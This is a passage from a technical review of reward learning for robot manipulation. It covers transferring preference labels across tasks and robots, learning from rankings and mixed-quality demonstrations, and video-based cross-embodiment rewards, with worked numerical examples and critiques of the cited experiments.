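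Matching differences has an advantage over matching single segments because two tasks can share a contrast, such as "approaches directly" against "wanders", even when the movements look different. But it does not remove the reversal problem. Swapping the segments in a pair changes the sign of their difference, and if all the differences change sign, the distances among them stay the same while every label reverses. PrefO2O puts both tasks into one learned space, so ordinary optimal transport could compare positions directly and would detect the change of sign. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the Gromov–Wasserstein version. Their reward model starts with the direction it learned from the source labels, which may help correct reversed pseudo-labels.

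### PrefO2O's results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks: five from Meta-World, two from Robosuite (another collection of simulated arm tasks), and one with a walking robot. PrefO2O did better than PEARL and the few-shot method on all of them. It matched or beat PEBBLE trained on scripted target labels and, on some tasks, a robot trained on the true reward. Better labels alone can't explain a win over perfect labels, but PrefO2O also starts with a partly trained reward model, while the robots it beat learned from scratch.

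For transfer between robots, all of which were arms with grippers, the labels came from Robosuite and the target task was in Meta-World, or the reverse. PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points compared with transfer on the same robot. The different body may account for only part of this drop, because the source tasks also changed and Meta-World targets had only two source tasks instead of three.

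Wang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using source tasks with the same robot. Removing the learned space hurt performance most consistently. Removing only the autoencoder, or training the parts separately, hurt it less. Without the pre-trained reward model, the robot learned more slowly at first but often caught up. Using confidence weights and gradually introducing unfamiliar pairs made little difference on two easier arm tasks, but helped with stacking cubes and walking.

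The hardware test ran policies trained in simulation on a Kinova arm. PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, while PEARL succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10, respectively. Chance is unlikely to explain the combined difference of 13 successes in 20 trials against 3 in 20.

### How fair the comparisons are

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method had at most 400 labels in this test, including 100 from the target task, compared with 1.5 million in its original experiments. Wang and colleagues put the original requirement at roughly ten thousand labels, which understates it by a factor of 150. Their test is fair for a laboratory with a few hundred labels, but it is not evidence that the method fails with the amount of data it was designed for.

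PEARL had a different disadvantage, because it was built for recordings that already contain good and bad attempts, and Wang and colleagues ran it during live training. Early in training, a robot produces almost only bad attempts, so PEARL's matching has to treat some failures as successes. PEARL also works best with labels for every pair of source segments. A hundred labelled pairs can contain up to 200 different segments, which form 19,900 possible pairs, so most of the pairs PEARL would look up have no label.

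Wang and colleagues also added zeros to the shorter recordings until all had the same length, so that PEARL could handle different robots. This change was probably harmless, because extra zeros don't change the distances within a task and so don't affect a Gromov–Wasserstein matching.

In the cross-robot comparison, Wang and colleagues report that the label accuracy of both PEARL and RL-VLM-F fell to a small fraction of its former level when the source robot changed. Reversed matchings could explain PEARL's drop. RL-VLM-F's drop is hard to explain, because that method uses no source labels. It has GPT-4o, a model from 2024, compare images of the robot's attempts at the target task only, so changing the source robot should make no difference. Until someone explains this drop, the size of PrefO2O's advantage across robots is uncertain.

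The most informative comparison is between PrefO2O and a version of it without the learned space. That version matched raw recordings, much as PEARL does, but kept PrefO2O's source labels, training loop and pre-trained reward. Its worse results are more direct evidence than PEARL's that the learned space helps, at least for transfer on the same robot.

### Asking for the reason

A person can also say why one attempt is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasons in a method called ReCouPLe. A language model, kept fixed during training, converts the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A trainable network converts a segment into a list φ, and the segment's reward is the dot product φ · θ.

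ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason,

φ₁ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ,

and the remainder, φ₂ = φ − φ₁. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the reward from φ₁, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. A second loss stops the remainder from explaining it, either by making φ₂ · θ equal for both segments or by keeping its influence smaller than that of the reason.

Suppose φ is (3, 1) for segment A and (1, 4) for segment B, and the task is (1, 1). A person prefers A because it "lifts the puck cleanly", a reason represented by (1, 0). The total reward is 4 for A and 5 for B, which contradicts that preference. Along the reason, A scores 3 and B scores 1, while in the remainder A scores 1 and B scores 4. Training widens the first gap and closes the second, instead of raising A's score through any available feature, such as the colour of the table.

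The reasons also provide the direction that distances lack. "Finishes at the goal" describes good behaviour in every task where it applies, and it is always represented by the same list of numbers. To score a new task, ReCouPLe needs only a written description of it.

Hwang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 pairs from each of three Meta-World tasks and tested it on a fourth, picking up a puck and placing it at a goal. The two versions of ReCouPLe predicted 66.3% and 62.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 54.7% for a model trained without reasons. A model that used the reasons only as an extra training target reached 55.3%, so the split matters more than the additional text. The accuracy is modest, but all four models stayed below 66% even on the most similar training task, which was the same task with a wall added.

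All the tests were in simulation, and a program generated both the preferences and the reasons from the parts of the benchmark's reward. People may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered, but they may not have to give many. In a separate test, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, whose colours were swapped after training. ReCouPLe judged 82.0% of preference pairs correctly when every label had a reason and 78.3% when a quarter did. An ordinary reward model, which had learned to rely on colour, judged 54.0% correctly.

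### Recognising how a task was done

Sometimes neither of two behaviours is better in general. One user may want a robot to grasp a mug low and another high, and either may change their mind. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SPT, a method for transferring control over such choices. Its labels name a style, such as "grasp low", without ranking it above the alternative.

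SPT first trains one network on source demonstrations with style labels. The network learns to act in a requested style and to recognise the style of a recorded demonstration. A frozen copy of this recogniser then labels the demonstrations of the target task, and the policy trains further on those demonstrations and labels. Afterwards, the user can request either style by name.

Hong and colleagues tested five choices in simulation, including grasp height and distance from obstacles. For each choice, they had 1,600 labelled demonstrations from eight source tasks and 100 unlabelled ones from a target task. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the target demonstrations correctly. The policy followed the requested style in 83.8% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained on the target demonstrations without style labels. The two policies completed the task about equally often.

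The styles also carried over to quite different tasks on a real arm. The robot learned near and far paths around an obstacle in a pick-and-place task and used them when pushing a bowl. It learned direct and bank shots in air hockey and used them in billiards. It followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 without the labels.

The policies needed correct labels to follow the requested style. In further tests of grasp height and placement, shuffling the recogniser's labels reduced style-following to between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. But a person can provide much of the benefit by labelling a few demonstrations. Policies trained on ten target demonstrations with true style labels followed the request in 86% and 75% of trials, compared with 90% and 83% for SPT with 100 demonstrations.

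SPT avoids the reversal problem because "low" means the same in both tasks. But it needs a fixed list of styles, and the target demonstrations must include all of them. It also doesn't learn a reward, so it provides no way to judge whether an attempt at the new task was good.

### Which preferences can transfer

Suppose two people want to use the same recordings of a robot moving a drawer in and out. One wants the robot to open the drawer, and the other wants it to close the drawer. An algorithm given the same source labels and the same unlabelled recordings will produce the same pseudo-labels for both people, so the pseudo-labels will be wrong for one of them. Better matching can't fix this, because the recordings don't show which outcome each person wants.

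Information about the target task's goal has to come from something other than the transferred labels. ReCouPLe gets it from the task description, and SPT gets it from demonstrations of the target task. In PEARL's tests, the recordings contained some of this information, since they came from robots already learning the target task. PrefO2O has no such source, but most benchmark tasks with an arm begin the same way, with the hand moving to an object. Wang and colleagues found that their learned preference direction was most closely related to progress towards the object, then to the directness of the path, and least to smoothness. Labels that reward approaching the object help with both opening and closing a drawer, but they can't distinguish the two tasks.

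Preferences about how a robot moves are more likely to transfer. Smoothness, for instance, is defined the same way for any arm and task. Even these preferences can depend on the situation, such as how full a cup is. Transfer also gets harder as tasks become less alike. Liu and colleagues found lower label accuracy for less similar pairs of tasks, and PEARL did worse on simulated walking and running, where tasks differed widely.

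A few labels from the target task can show whether the goal has changed. If 75% of the pseudo-labels are correct, at least six of ten new human labels will agree with them about 92% of the time. If the goal is the opposite and only 25% are correct, that much agreement occurs about 2% of the time. The same labels can also train the reward model. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5 of PEARL's 100 transferred labels for window opening with scripted ones, the robot did better than with 100 scripted labels.

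## Using demonstrations of mixed quality

A laboratory with no preference labels to reuse may still have recordings of people operating the robot with varying skill. If the recordings all come from the same robot, most differences between them reflect how well the person did the task. An algorithm can learn from those differences even if no recording shows the task done well.

### Why imitation copies faults

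The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Training penalises every departure from the recordings, whether the recorded action was good or bad. If an operator opens a drawer by 5, 10 and 15 cm in three demonstrations, the cloned policy will probably stop somewhere in that range, and nothing in its training favours opening the drawer to 30 cm. Random mistakes partly cancel out, so a clone can be slightly better than its demonstrator, but it keeps any fault that all the demonstrations share.

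Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The usual versions have the same limit, because they look for a reward that makes the demonstrations close to optimal. A reward of zero at every step meets that requirement, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX tries to learn a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and the algorithm fits a reward model to pairs from that ranking with the Bradley–Terry loss.

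The three drawer demonstrations are ranked by how far the drawer opens, and the total reward is w points per centimetre. With w = 0.2, the totals are 1, 2 and 3. The model gives each neighbouring pair a 73% chance of being in the right order and the outer pair 88%, for a total loss of 0.75. Doubling w cuts the loss to 0.27, so training increases w. At w = 0.4, the best demonstration scores 6, and an attempt that opens the drawer by 30 cm scores 12, although no demonstration opened it that far. A robot that practises with this reward will learn to open the drawer all the way.

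The ranking alone doesn't guarantee this. A reward that rises up to 15 cm and then falls would fit the three demonstrations equally well. Extrapolation works only if both the reward model and the person's preference continue the trend. Someone who ranks faster demonstrations higher may not want the robot to move as fast as it can.

For the locomotion tests, the demonstrations came from simulated robots at successive points in training and were ranked by the true reward. T-REX cut them into 50-step segments and drew 5,000 random pairs, labelling each pair by the ranks of the demonstrations its segments came from. The table gives the distance each robot travelled.

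| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| One-legged hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Four-legged ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The ant did much worse than its best demonstration because its learned reward was only loosely related to the true one. When T-REX was given the worst nine half-cheetah demonstrations, which showed the robot crawling, the robot learned to crawl faster but not to run upright.

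T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, but a person who makes no mistakes can rank all 12 with about 30 well-chosen comparisons.

People sometimes rank demonstrations incorrectly. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations and collected six labels per pair, or at least 396 per game. The majority label agreed with the true reward on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games, but it scored almost nothing in the racing game, where agreement was lowest.

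Ranking the locomotion demonstrations from earliest to latest in the robot's training worked about as well as using the true ranking in most tests. A laboratory could try this with an operator's recordings if the operator improved with practice.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes D-REX, which needs no ranking from a person. D-REX trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning, then runs that policy with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the robot takes a random action with probability ε at each step. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and passes the ranking to T-REX.

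If the clone picks the right action with probability β, and random actions are almost always wrong, the share of wrong actions is

1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.6, the share is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The ranking is therefore informative only if the clone is clearly better than random.

D-REX produced 100 runs at 20 noise levels from one demonstration of 1,000 steps. The half-cheetah scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration and −116 for the cloned policy. The hopper averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but its results varied widely, and a standard imitation method reached 2,700. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, a set that included seven Atari games. Each score is the best of three training runs, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

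Adding noise can't reveal a fault that is present in every demonstration. If the operator always holds a cup by the rim, the clone does too. The noisy runs drop the cup, so the reward model learns to favour holding the rim. A person could correct this by recording a demonstration that uses the handle and ranking it higher than the others.

### When the reward measures length

Now suppose the three drawer recordings last 20, 40 and 60 steps, because the operator opened the drawer further by pulling for longer. A reward of 0.05 per step, whatever the drawer does, gives totals of 1, 2 and 3. The loss is 0.75, exactly as it was for 0.2 points per centimetre, so the ranking can't distinguish the two rewards. They score new behaviour very differently:

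| New attempt | 0.2 points per centimetre | 0.05 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer 30 cm in 30 steps | 6 | 1.5 |
| Waits 100 steps without touching it | 0 | 5 |

A robot trained on the reward per step would learn to wait. Comparing segments of equal length helps, because a constant reward then cancels out, but it doesn't always solve the problem. T-REX used segments of equal length in Pong, yet its reward model learned to assign higher rewards to long games without a clear winner.

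D-REX had similar trouble on Atari. Its reward model often gave a little reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. To discourage this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. They also trained agents on a constant reward of +1 per step for comparison. D-REX did better than these agents in six of seven games, but they still beat the best demonstration in three, so a robot can outperform its demonstrator without learning much about the task.

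Before training, a designer can check whether higher-ranked demonstrations also tend to be longer. If they do, adding a short good demonstration and a long bad one would weaken that correlation.

### A guarantee of beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which the robot is certain to do better than its demonstrator. Let J* be the expected total reward of the best policy and J_D the average total of the demonstrations, both measured by the true reward and with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The guarantee holds if

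J* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ),

where e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and d measures how far the trained robot's behaviour is from the best policy's. The proof assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features.

With γ = 0.9, e = 0.1 and d = 1, the right-hand side is 3, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best policy by more than 3 points. With γ = 0.99, the gap must exceed 21 points. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, but the error e must be smaller when distant rewards matter more. The robot may succeed even when the condition fails. In practice nobody can check the condition, because e includes errors in situations that no demonstration covers.

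### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Comparisons can correct what demonstrations get wrong. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed an early method for this called DemPref. Its reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the gripper's distance from a goal. The demonstrations determine how plausible each list of weights w is before the person answers any questions:

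P(w) ∝ exp(β × Σ R_w(demonstration)),

where R_w is the total reward under those weights, the sum runs over the demonstrations, and β expresses how skilled the demonstrator is assumed to be.

Suppose reward A gives every demonstration 1 point more than reward B does, and β = 1. One demonstration makes A 2.7 times as plausible as B, and three make it 20 times as plausible. If B is right, an answer with a probability of 73% under B and 27% under A multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.7, so it takes three such answers to undo the three demonstrations.

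This may be why more demonstrations didn't always help. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions gave as accurate a reward as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. On the arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one.

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay low. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. Significantly more people judged the robot trained with DemPref better at the task and preferred that system. They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that each question took 45 seconds to compute.

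### Treating both as partial orderings

When a neural network trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons, it can forget what it learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which trains on both throughout. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown who worked on T-REX and D-REX.) LEOPARD turns all the feedback into partial orderings, which rank some behaviours above others but needn't rank every pair. A comparison orders two segments. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above all the robot's own attempts and failed ones below them.

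For each behaviour i that has others below it, the model assigns the probability

Pᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + Σ exp(Rₖ)),

where the sum runs over the behaviours ranked below i. With only one behaviour below, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a good demonstration has a total reward of 3, two of the robot's attempts have 1 and 0, and a failed demonstration has −1. The probabilities are 0.83 for the good demonstration and 0.88 and 0.73 for the two attempts. The loss is the sum of −ln P over these three probabilities, which is 0.63. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees that every ordered pair is ranked correctly, because a single reversed pair would add at least ln 2.

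Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 training runs each, using a program to generate all the feedback. With half the feedback as comparisons and half as good demonstrations, the half-cheetah scored 5,650, compared with at most 1,540 for training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. They also varied the mixture while keeping the overall amount of feedback roughly constant:

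| Feedback | Half-cheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Comparisons with good demonstrations worked consistently well, though some differences are within the margin of error. Adding failures helped in cliff walking, where the main danger is falling off, but hurt performance on both running robots. Part of the harm may come from replacing good demonstrations with failed ones. The failures were also extreme, because they came from agents trained to minimize reward, so they show little about the near misses in a real laboratory's recordings.

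LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the robot does, including later attempts that may be better, so it suits demonstrations that are already good. T-REX is meant for poor ones.

### Weighting demonstrations with a learned reward

A learned reward can also improve imitation by determining which parts of the demonstrations to copy. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward-aligned behaviour cloning, or RA-BC. Its reward model, also called SARM, estimates progress through a task from video, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is trained on demonstrations that people have divided into stages, such as flattening and folding a shirt, rather than on preference labels.

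For each short stretch of a demonstration, RA-BC calculates r, the progress at the end minus the progress at the start. The stretch gets a weight of 1 if r exceeds a threshold κ and 0 if r is negative. In between, the weight is

(r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r so far. Suppose κ = 0.05 and μ = σ = 0.02. A stretch that gains 0.06 gets full weight, one that gains 0.01 gets 0.375, and one that loses 0.01 gets none. The policy then imitates each stretch in proportion to its weight, so a clumsy demonstration can still contribute its good parts.

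Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding with a two-armed robot and used them to fine-tune a general-purpose robot policy in four ways. All four policies could pick up a shirt and put it on the table. The harder tests, with 12 trials each, separated them:

| Demonstrations used | Folds a flat shirt | Flattens and folds a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
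| Only those under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted with an older reward model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted with SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The improvement over equal weights is too large to be due to chance. The choice of reward model probably matters too, since the policy trained with SARM's weights succeeded in 18 of 24 trials, while the policy trained with weights from the older model, ReWiND, succeeded in 9. In a separate check, SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, while ReWiND sorted 27 correctly.

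A reward model trained on comparisons would need its zero point set before it could provide these weights. Its scores can all be off by the same constant, so a negative score wouldn't necessarily mean that the robot was getting further from completing the task. Someone could set the zero point, for instance, by scoring a few stretches in which the robot does nothing useful.

### Inferring quality from who made the recording

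*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of demonstrations from differences between operators. Its method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which operator performed each action. It models each operator's behaviour as a mixture of the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, and estimates those proportions during training.

Suppose two operators recorded the same number of actions, and 80% of the skilled operator's actions are good, compared with 20% of the other's. If f is the probability that an action is good, the probability that it came from the skilled operator is 0.2 + 0.6f. If the classifier's estimate of that second probability is 65%, f is 0.75.

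If the algorithm confuses the skilled operator with the unskilled one, it gets f = 0.25 and rewards the bad actions. The recordings fit both interpretations, so an expert has to judge at least one action to settle which is right. In simulation, LEOS-IL did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions. The shared-mixture assumption is strong for real operators, who may each have their own bad habits.

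### Discarding, ranking, weighting or learning from failures

Discarding poor demonstrations makes sense when plenty of good ones remain and a simple test can identify them. For shirt folding, duration was only a partial test of quality. Full demonstrations took one to three minutes, so the two-minute limit probably removed many demonstrations with shirts that were hard to flatten, which the robot needed to see. When there are only a dozen demonstrations, few can be discarded. In the T-REX experiments, behavioral cloning worked no better with only the best demonstrations than with all of them.

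Ranking is most useful when the only demonstrations are few and poor, provided the robot can practise safely or in a good simulator. The T-REX and D-REX results all come from simulated robots and video games, so they don't show how often a learned reward would lead to the wrong behaviour on a real arm. When it is practical to ask a person for comparisons, the DemPref study supports using their time for one careful demonstration and some comparison questions instead of several more demonstrations.

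When there are many recordings and the robot can't practise, weighting has the strongest evidence, though that evidence comes from one task. Weighting also requires a reward model that can recognise progress. Training SARM for shirt folding took about 700 recordings that people had divided into stages.

Failures are more clearly useful for training a reward model than for training a policy directly. SARM was trained partly on artificial failures, made by playing parts of successful videos backwards. Without them, it correctly sorted only 30 of the 36 robot attempts and scored the failed ones too highly. A laboratory can therefore keep its failed recordings to train or test the reward model, while giving the failed parts no weight in imitation learning.

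## Carrying a reward to a different robot

When a laboratory replaces a robot arm, the new arm can't copy the old recordings. A command that turns the fourth joint by 10 degrees moves two arms to different places, and the new arm may not have a fourth joint. Videos of people contain no motor commands. A reward avoids this problem if it scores the result, such as how far a drawer is open, because any robot that can reach the drawer can learn from it. The new robot still has to practise, but it can find movements that suit its body.

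### How a reward gets tied to one body

A learned reward may still depend on the demonstrator's body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to an ambiguity in demonstrations. Let Φ be any function that gives each situation a number. Replacing the reward r with

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged, where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount on later rewards. An expert's demonstrations therefore fit r and r̂ equally well, and an algorithm may learn either.

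This difference matters when the reward is used on a new robot. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 when the hand is at a drawer handle and 0 elsewhere. On the first robot, the command "extend" moves the hand to the handle, so r̂ adds 5 points for that command and subtracts them when the hand withdraws. The new robot has a shorter arm, so the same command leaves its hand short of the handle. If the algorithm learned a score for each combination of situation and command, the new robot still gets 5 points every time it tries to extend, and it can keep collecting them indefinitely without touching the drawer.

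A reward that depends only on the situation can't favor a command in this way. Fu and colleagues proved that if such a reward produces the right policy on one robot, it also does so under any other dynamics. The proof needs a technical condition on the first robot's dynamics. It also assumes that the true reward depends only on the situation, so it doesn't cover preferences about the actions themselves, such as using little force.

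Without such a restriction, transfer is hard to guarantee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of methods leaves the reward too ambiguous to ensure the right policy under new dynamics. Observing experts with different bodies helps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which one expert is enough for small changes in dynamics, and two or more experts with sufficiently different dynamics are enough for any change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) significantly reduces the number of demonstrations needed by letting the algorithm choose which dynamics to observe next.

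These results are about demonstrations, but learning from comparisons may lead to the same problem. If people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues suggest, a reward model can learn how good each action is relative to the best one. Fu and colleagues note that this score depends heavily on the demonstrator's dynamics, because the best action for one body may be a poor one for another.

### Lining up successful videos

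*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward from videos of several different bodies doing the same task. The videos need no preference labels or record of the actions, but each must end in success.

1. A neural network φ converts each video frame into a list of features, 32 numbers in the main tests.
2. The network trains with temporal cycle-consistency. The algorithm picks frame t of one video, finds the best match for it in a second video, and then looks for the best match for that in the first video. If it arrives at frame μ, the loss is (μ − t)². Each match is a weighted average over all the frames, in which a frame at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²).
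3. The algorithm averages the features of the last frame of every video. This average, g, represents the goal.
4. The reward for a situation s is −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ, the negative squared distance to the goal, where κ is a constant that keeps the rewards in a convenient range.

Suppose each frame has only one feature, and a fast robot's three frames have the values 0, 2 and 4. A slower robot takes six frames, with values 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The fast robot's second frame matches a frame with the value 2 in the slow robot's video, and that frame matches back to the fast robot's second frame. The loss is zero, even though one robot took twice as long. The features therefore measure progress through the task instead of elapsed time, and the reward does not require a robot to keep pace with a reference video.

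Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simple two-dimensional simulation called X-MAGICAL, in which a robot pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The robot can be a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two movable fingers. The long stick sweeps up all the blocks at once and takes 48 steps on average, while the gripper often moves one block at a time and takes 111.

XIRL left out each of four robot bodies in turn, learned a reward from videos of the other three, and trained the omitted body with that reward. The robots learned faster than with the other learned rewards, and at least as fast as with the benchmark's true reward. The true reward is the share of blocks in the target zone, so it stays at zero until the first block arrives. XIRL's reward rises before then, as the robot makes progress.

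XIRL also learned a reward from videos of people. A simulated Sawyer arm trained with that reward learned to push a puck, and it learned faster than with the simulation's own reward. In another test, Zakka and colleagues filmed nine manipulators, including a bare hand, tweezers and kitchen tongs, moving five pens into one cup and then into another. They plotted the learned reward for a few new videos. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward ended at about half its final value for a complete transfer. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

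### What failed demonstrations break

Both the alignment and the goal depend on every video ending in success. In a failed video where the blocks never move, every frame has the value 0. When the fast robot above, with the values 0, 2 and 4, is compared with this video, its second frame matches 0, which leads back to about its first frame, for a loss of 0.96. The loss for its third frame is 3.9. Training reduces these losses by changing the features until the failed video also appears to pass through the stages of a success. This can happen if the features measure the robot's position instead of the blocks' positions.

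The goal is easier to get wrong. If half the videos end at 4 and half at 0, the averaged goal is 2, so the reward is highest when the task is half done. A person can correct the goal by picking out a few images of the completed task, but those images don't correct the alignment.

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, studied reward learning from videos that vary in both quality and embodiment. They took policies that could already do the X-MAGICAL task and added more and more random actions to produce 200 training videos per body, split evenly by how many blocks ended up in the zone. They trained the rewards on the 600 videos of the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, then used each reward to train the medium stick, with five runs per method.

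### Three ways to add human judgements

Mattson and colleagues tried three remedies, each with a different kind of label. A program gave all the labels from the true reward.

X-RLHF is ordinary preference learning from 5,000 comparisons, some of them between robots with different bodies. It needs no goal images and no alignment, but at seven seconds per comparison, a person would need almost ten hours to label them all.

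Comparing different bodies again means comparing videos of unequal length, because the long stick had less time for the task. Mattson and colleagues therefore labelled the video with the higher average reward per step as better, but the Bradley–Terry model still adds up the scores. Suppose a long stick averages 0.33 points over 50 steps and a short stick averages 0.25 over 100. The label favours the long stick, but the totals are about 17 and 25, so the model would favour the short stick even with the true reward. A reward model can fit such labels only by distorting the scores.

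XTriplets trains the features on rankings of three videos, as Tian and colleagues do, but its reward is the distance to the goal, as in XIRL. Training used 128,000 such rankings, far more than a person could provide.

XIRL-Buckets keeps XIRL's alignment but applies it only to videos of similar quality. It sorts the videos by rating into 18 groups of 32. Failed videos are then aligned with other failures, so training no longer makes the features of a failed video match those of a successful one. XTriplets and XIRL-Buckets both take their goal from known images of the completed task.

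The roughly 600 ratings are about an eighth as many as X-RLHF's 5,000 comparisons, but each rating can contain more information. Choosing one of 18 classes provides up to 4.2 bits, so 600 ratings could contain about 2,500 bits, half the upper limit for 5,000 comparisons. None of Kharyal and colleagues' participants chose as many as 18 classes, however. The saving in viewing time is larger, because rating requires watching 600 videos once, while 5,000 comparisons require watching 10,000 clips.

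### Results on the medium stick

The table shows how well each reward ranked 400 new videos of the medium stick, and how well the robot did when it trained on that reward. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the ranking by total learned reward agrees with the ranking by total true reward. The goal classifier is a simpler method that scores how much an image looks like the completed task.

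| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% | Quickly pushes in all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but below XIRL on successful videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | Gets no block near the zone |

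XIRL did better than the true reward when it had 200 successful videos per body, but failed completely with the same number of mixed ones. Mattson and colleagues gave the version trained on mixed videos correct goal images, so the alignment must have caused the failure. Labels recovered much of the lost performance, but no method that used mixed videos did as well as XIRL with successful ones.

The result for XTriplets is surprising, because Tian and colleagues' similar method had carried a reward from a Franka arm to a Kuka arm. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the mixed data or their use of a simple distance in place of optimal transport. The formula Mattson and colleagues print also compares the second-best video's distance from the best with its distance from the worst, while Tian and colleagues measure both distances from the best. If the code follows the printed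 formula, training would tend to crowd the better videos together, making the last part of the task hard to learn. The paper is also inconsistent about how badly XTriplets did, since one passage puts it level with the goal classifier and another reports that it trained far better policies than the classifier did.

The change of body seems to have caused little of the trouble. X-RLHF's tau was between 0.79 and 0.81 on the three bodies it had trained on, and 0.80 on the medium stick. But the medium stick is an easy case, since its length is between two of the training bodies' lengths and it responds to the same commands. The gripper would have been a harder test, but Mattson and colleagues trained no policies with the gripper held out. The failures they used also came from random actions, which may look quite different from a human operator's mistakes.

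### Why the better ranking trained the worse robot

The reward XIRL learned from mixed videos ranked the recordings better than the XIRL-Buckets reward did, but the robot trained with it learned nothing useful. A ranking score weights every pair of recordings equally, whereas training pushes the robot towards whatever behaviour gets the highest reward.

Suppose there are five recordings, one success and four failures. A reward that ranks the success first but reverses the order of the failures orders 4 of the 10 pairs correctly, so its tau is −0.2. A robot could still learn the task from it, because success earns the most. Another reward ranks all five recordings correctly, for a tau of 1, but scores a robot that parks beside the zone without any blocks higher than the success. No recording shows this, so it doesn't affect the tau. A robot that practises with this reward will find the parking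 place and stay there.

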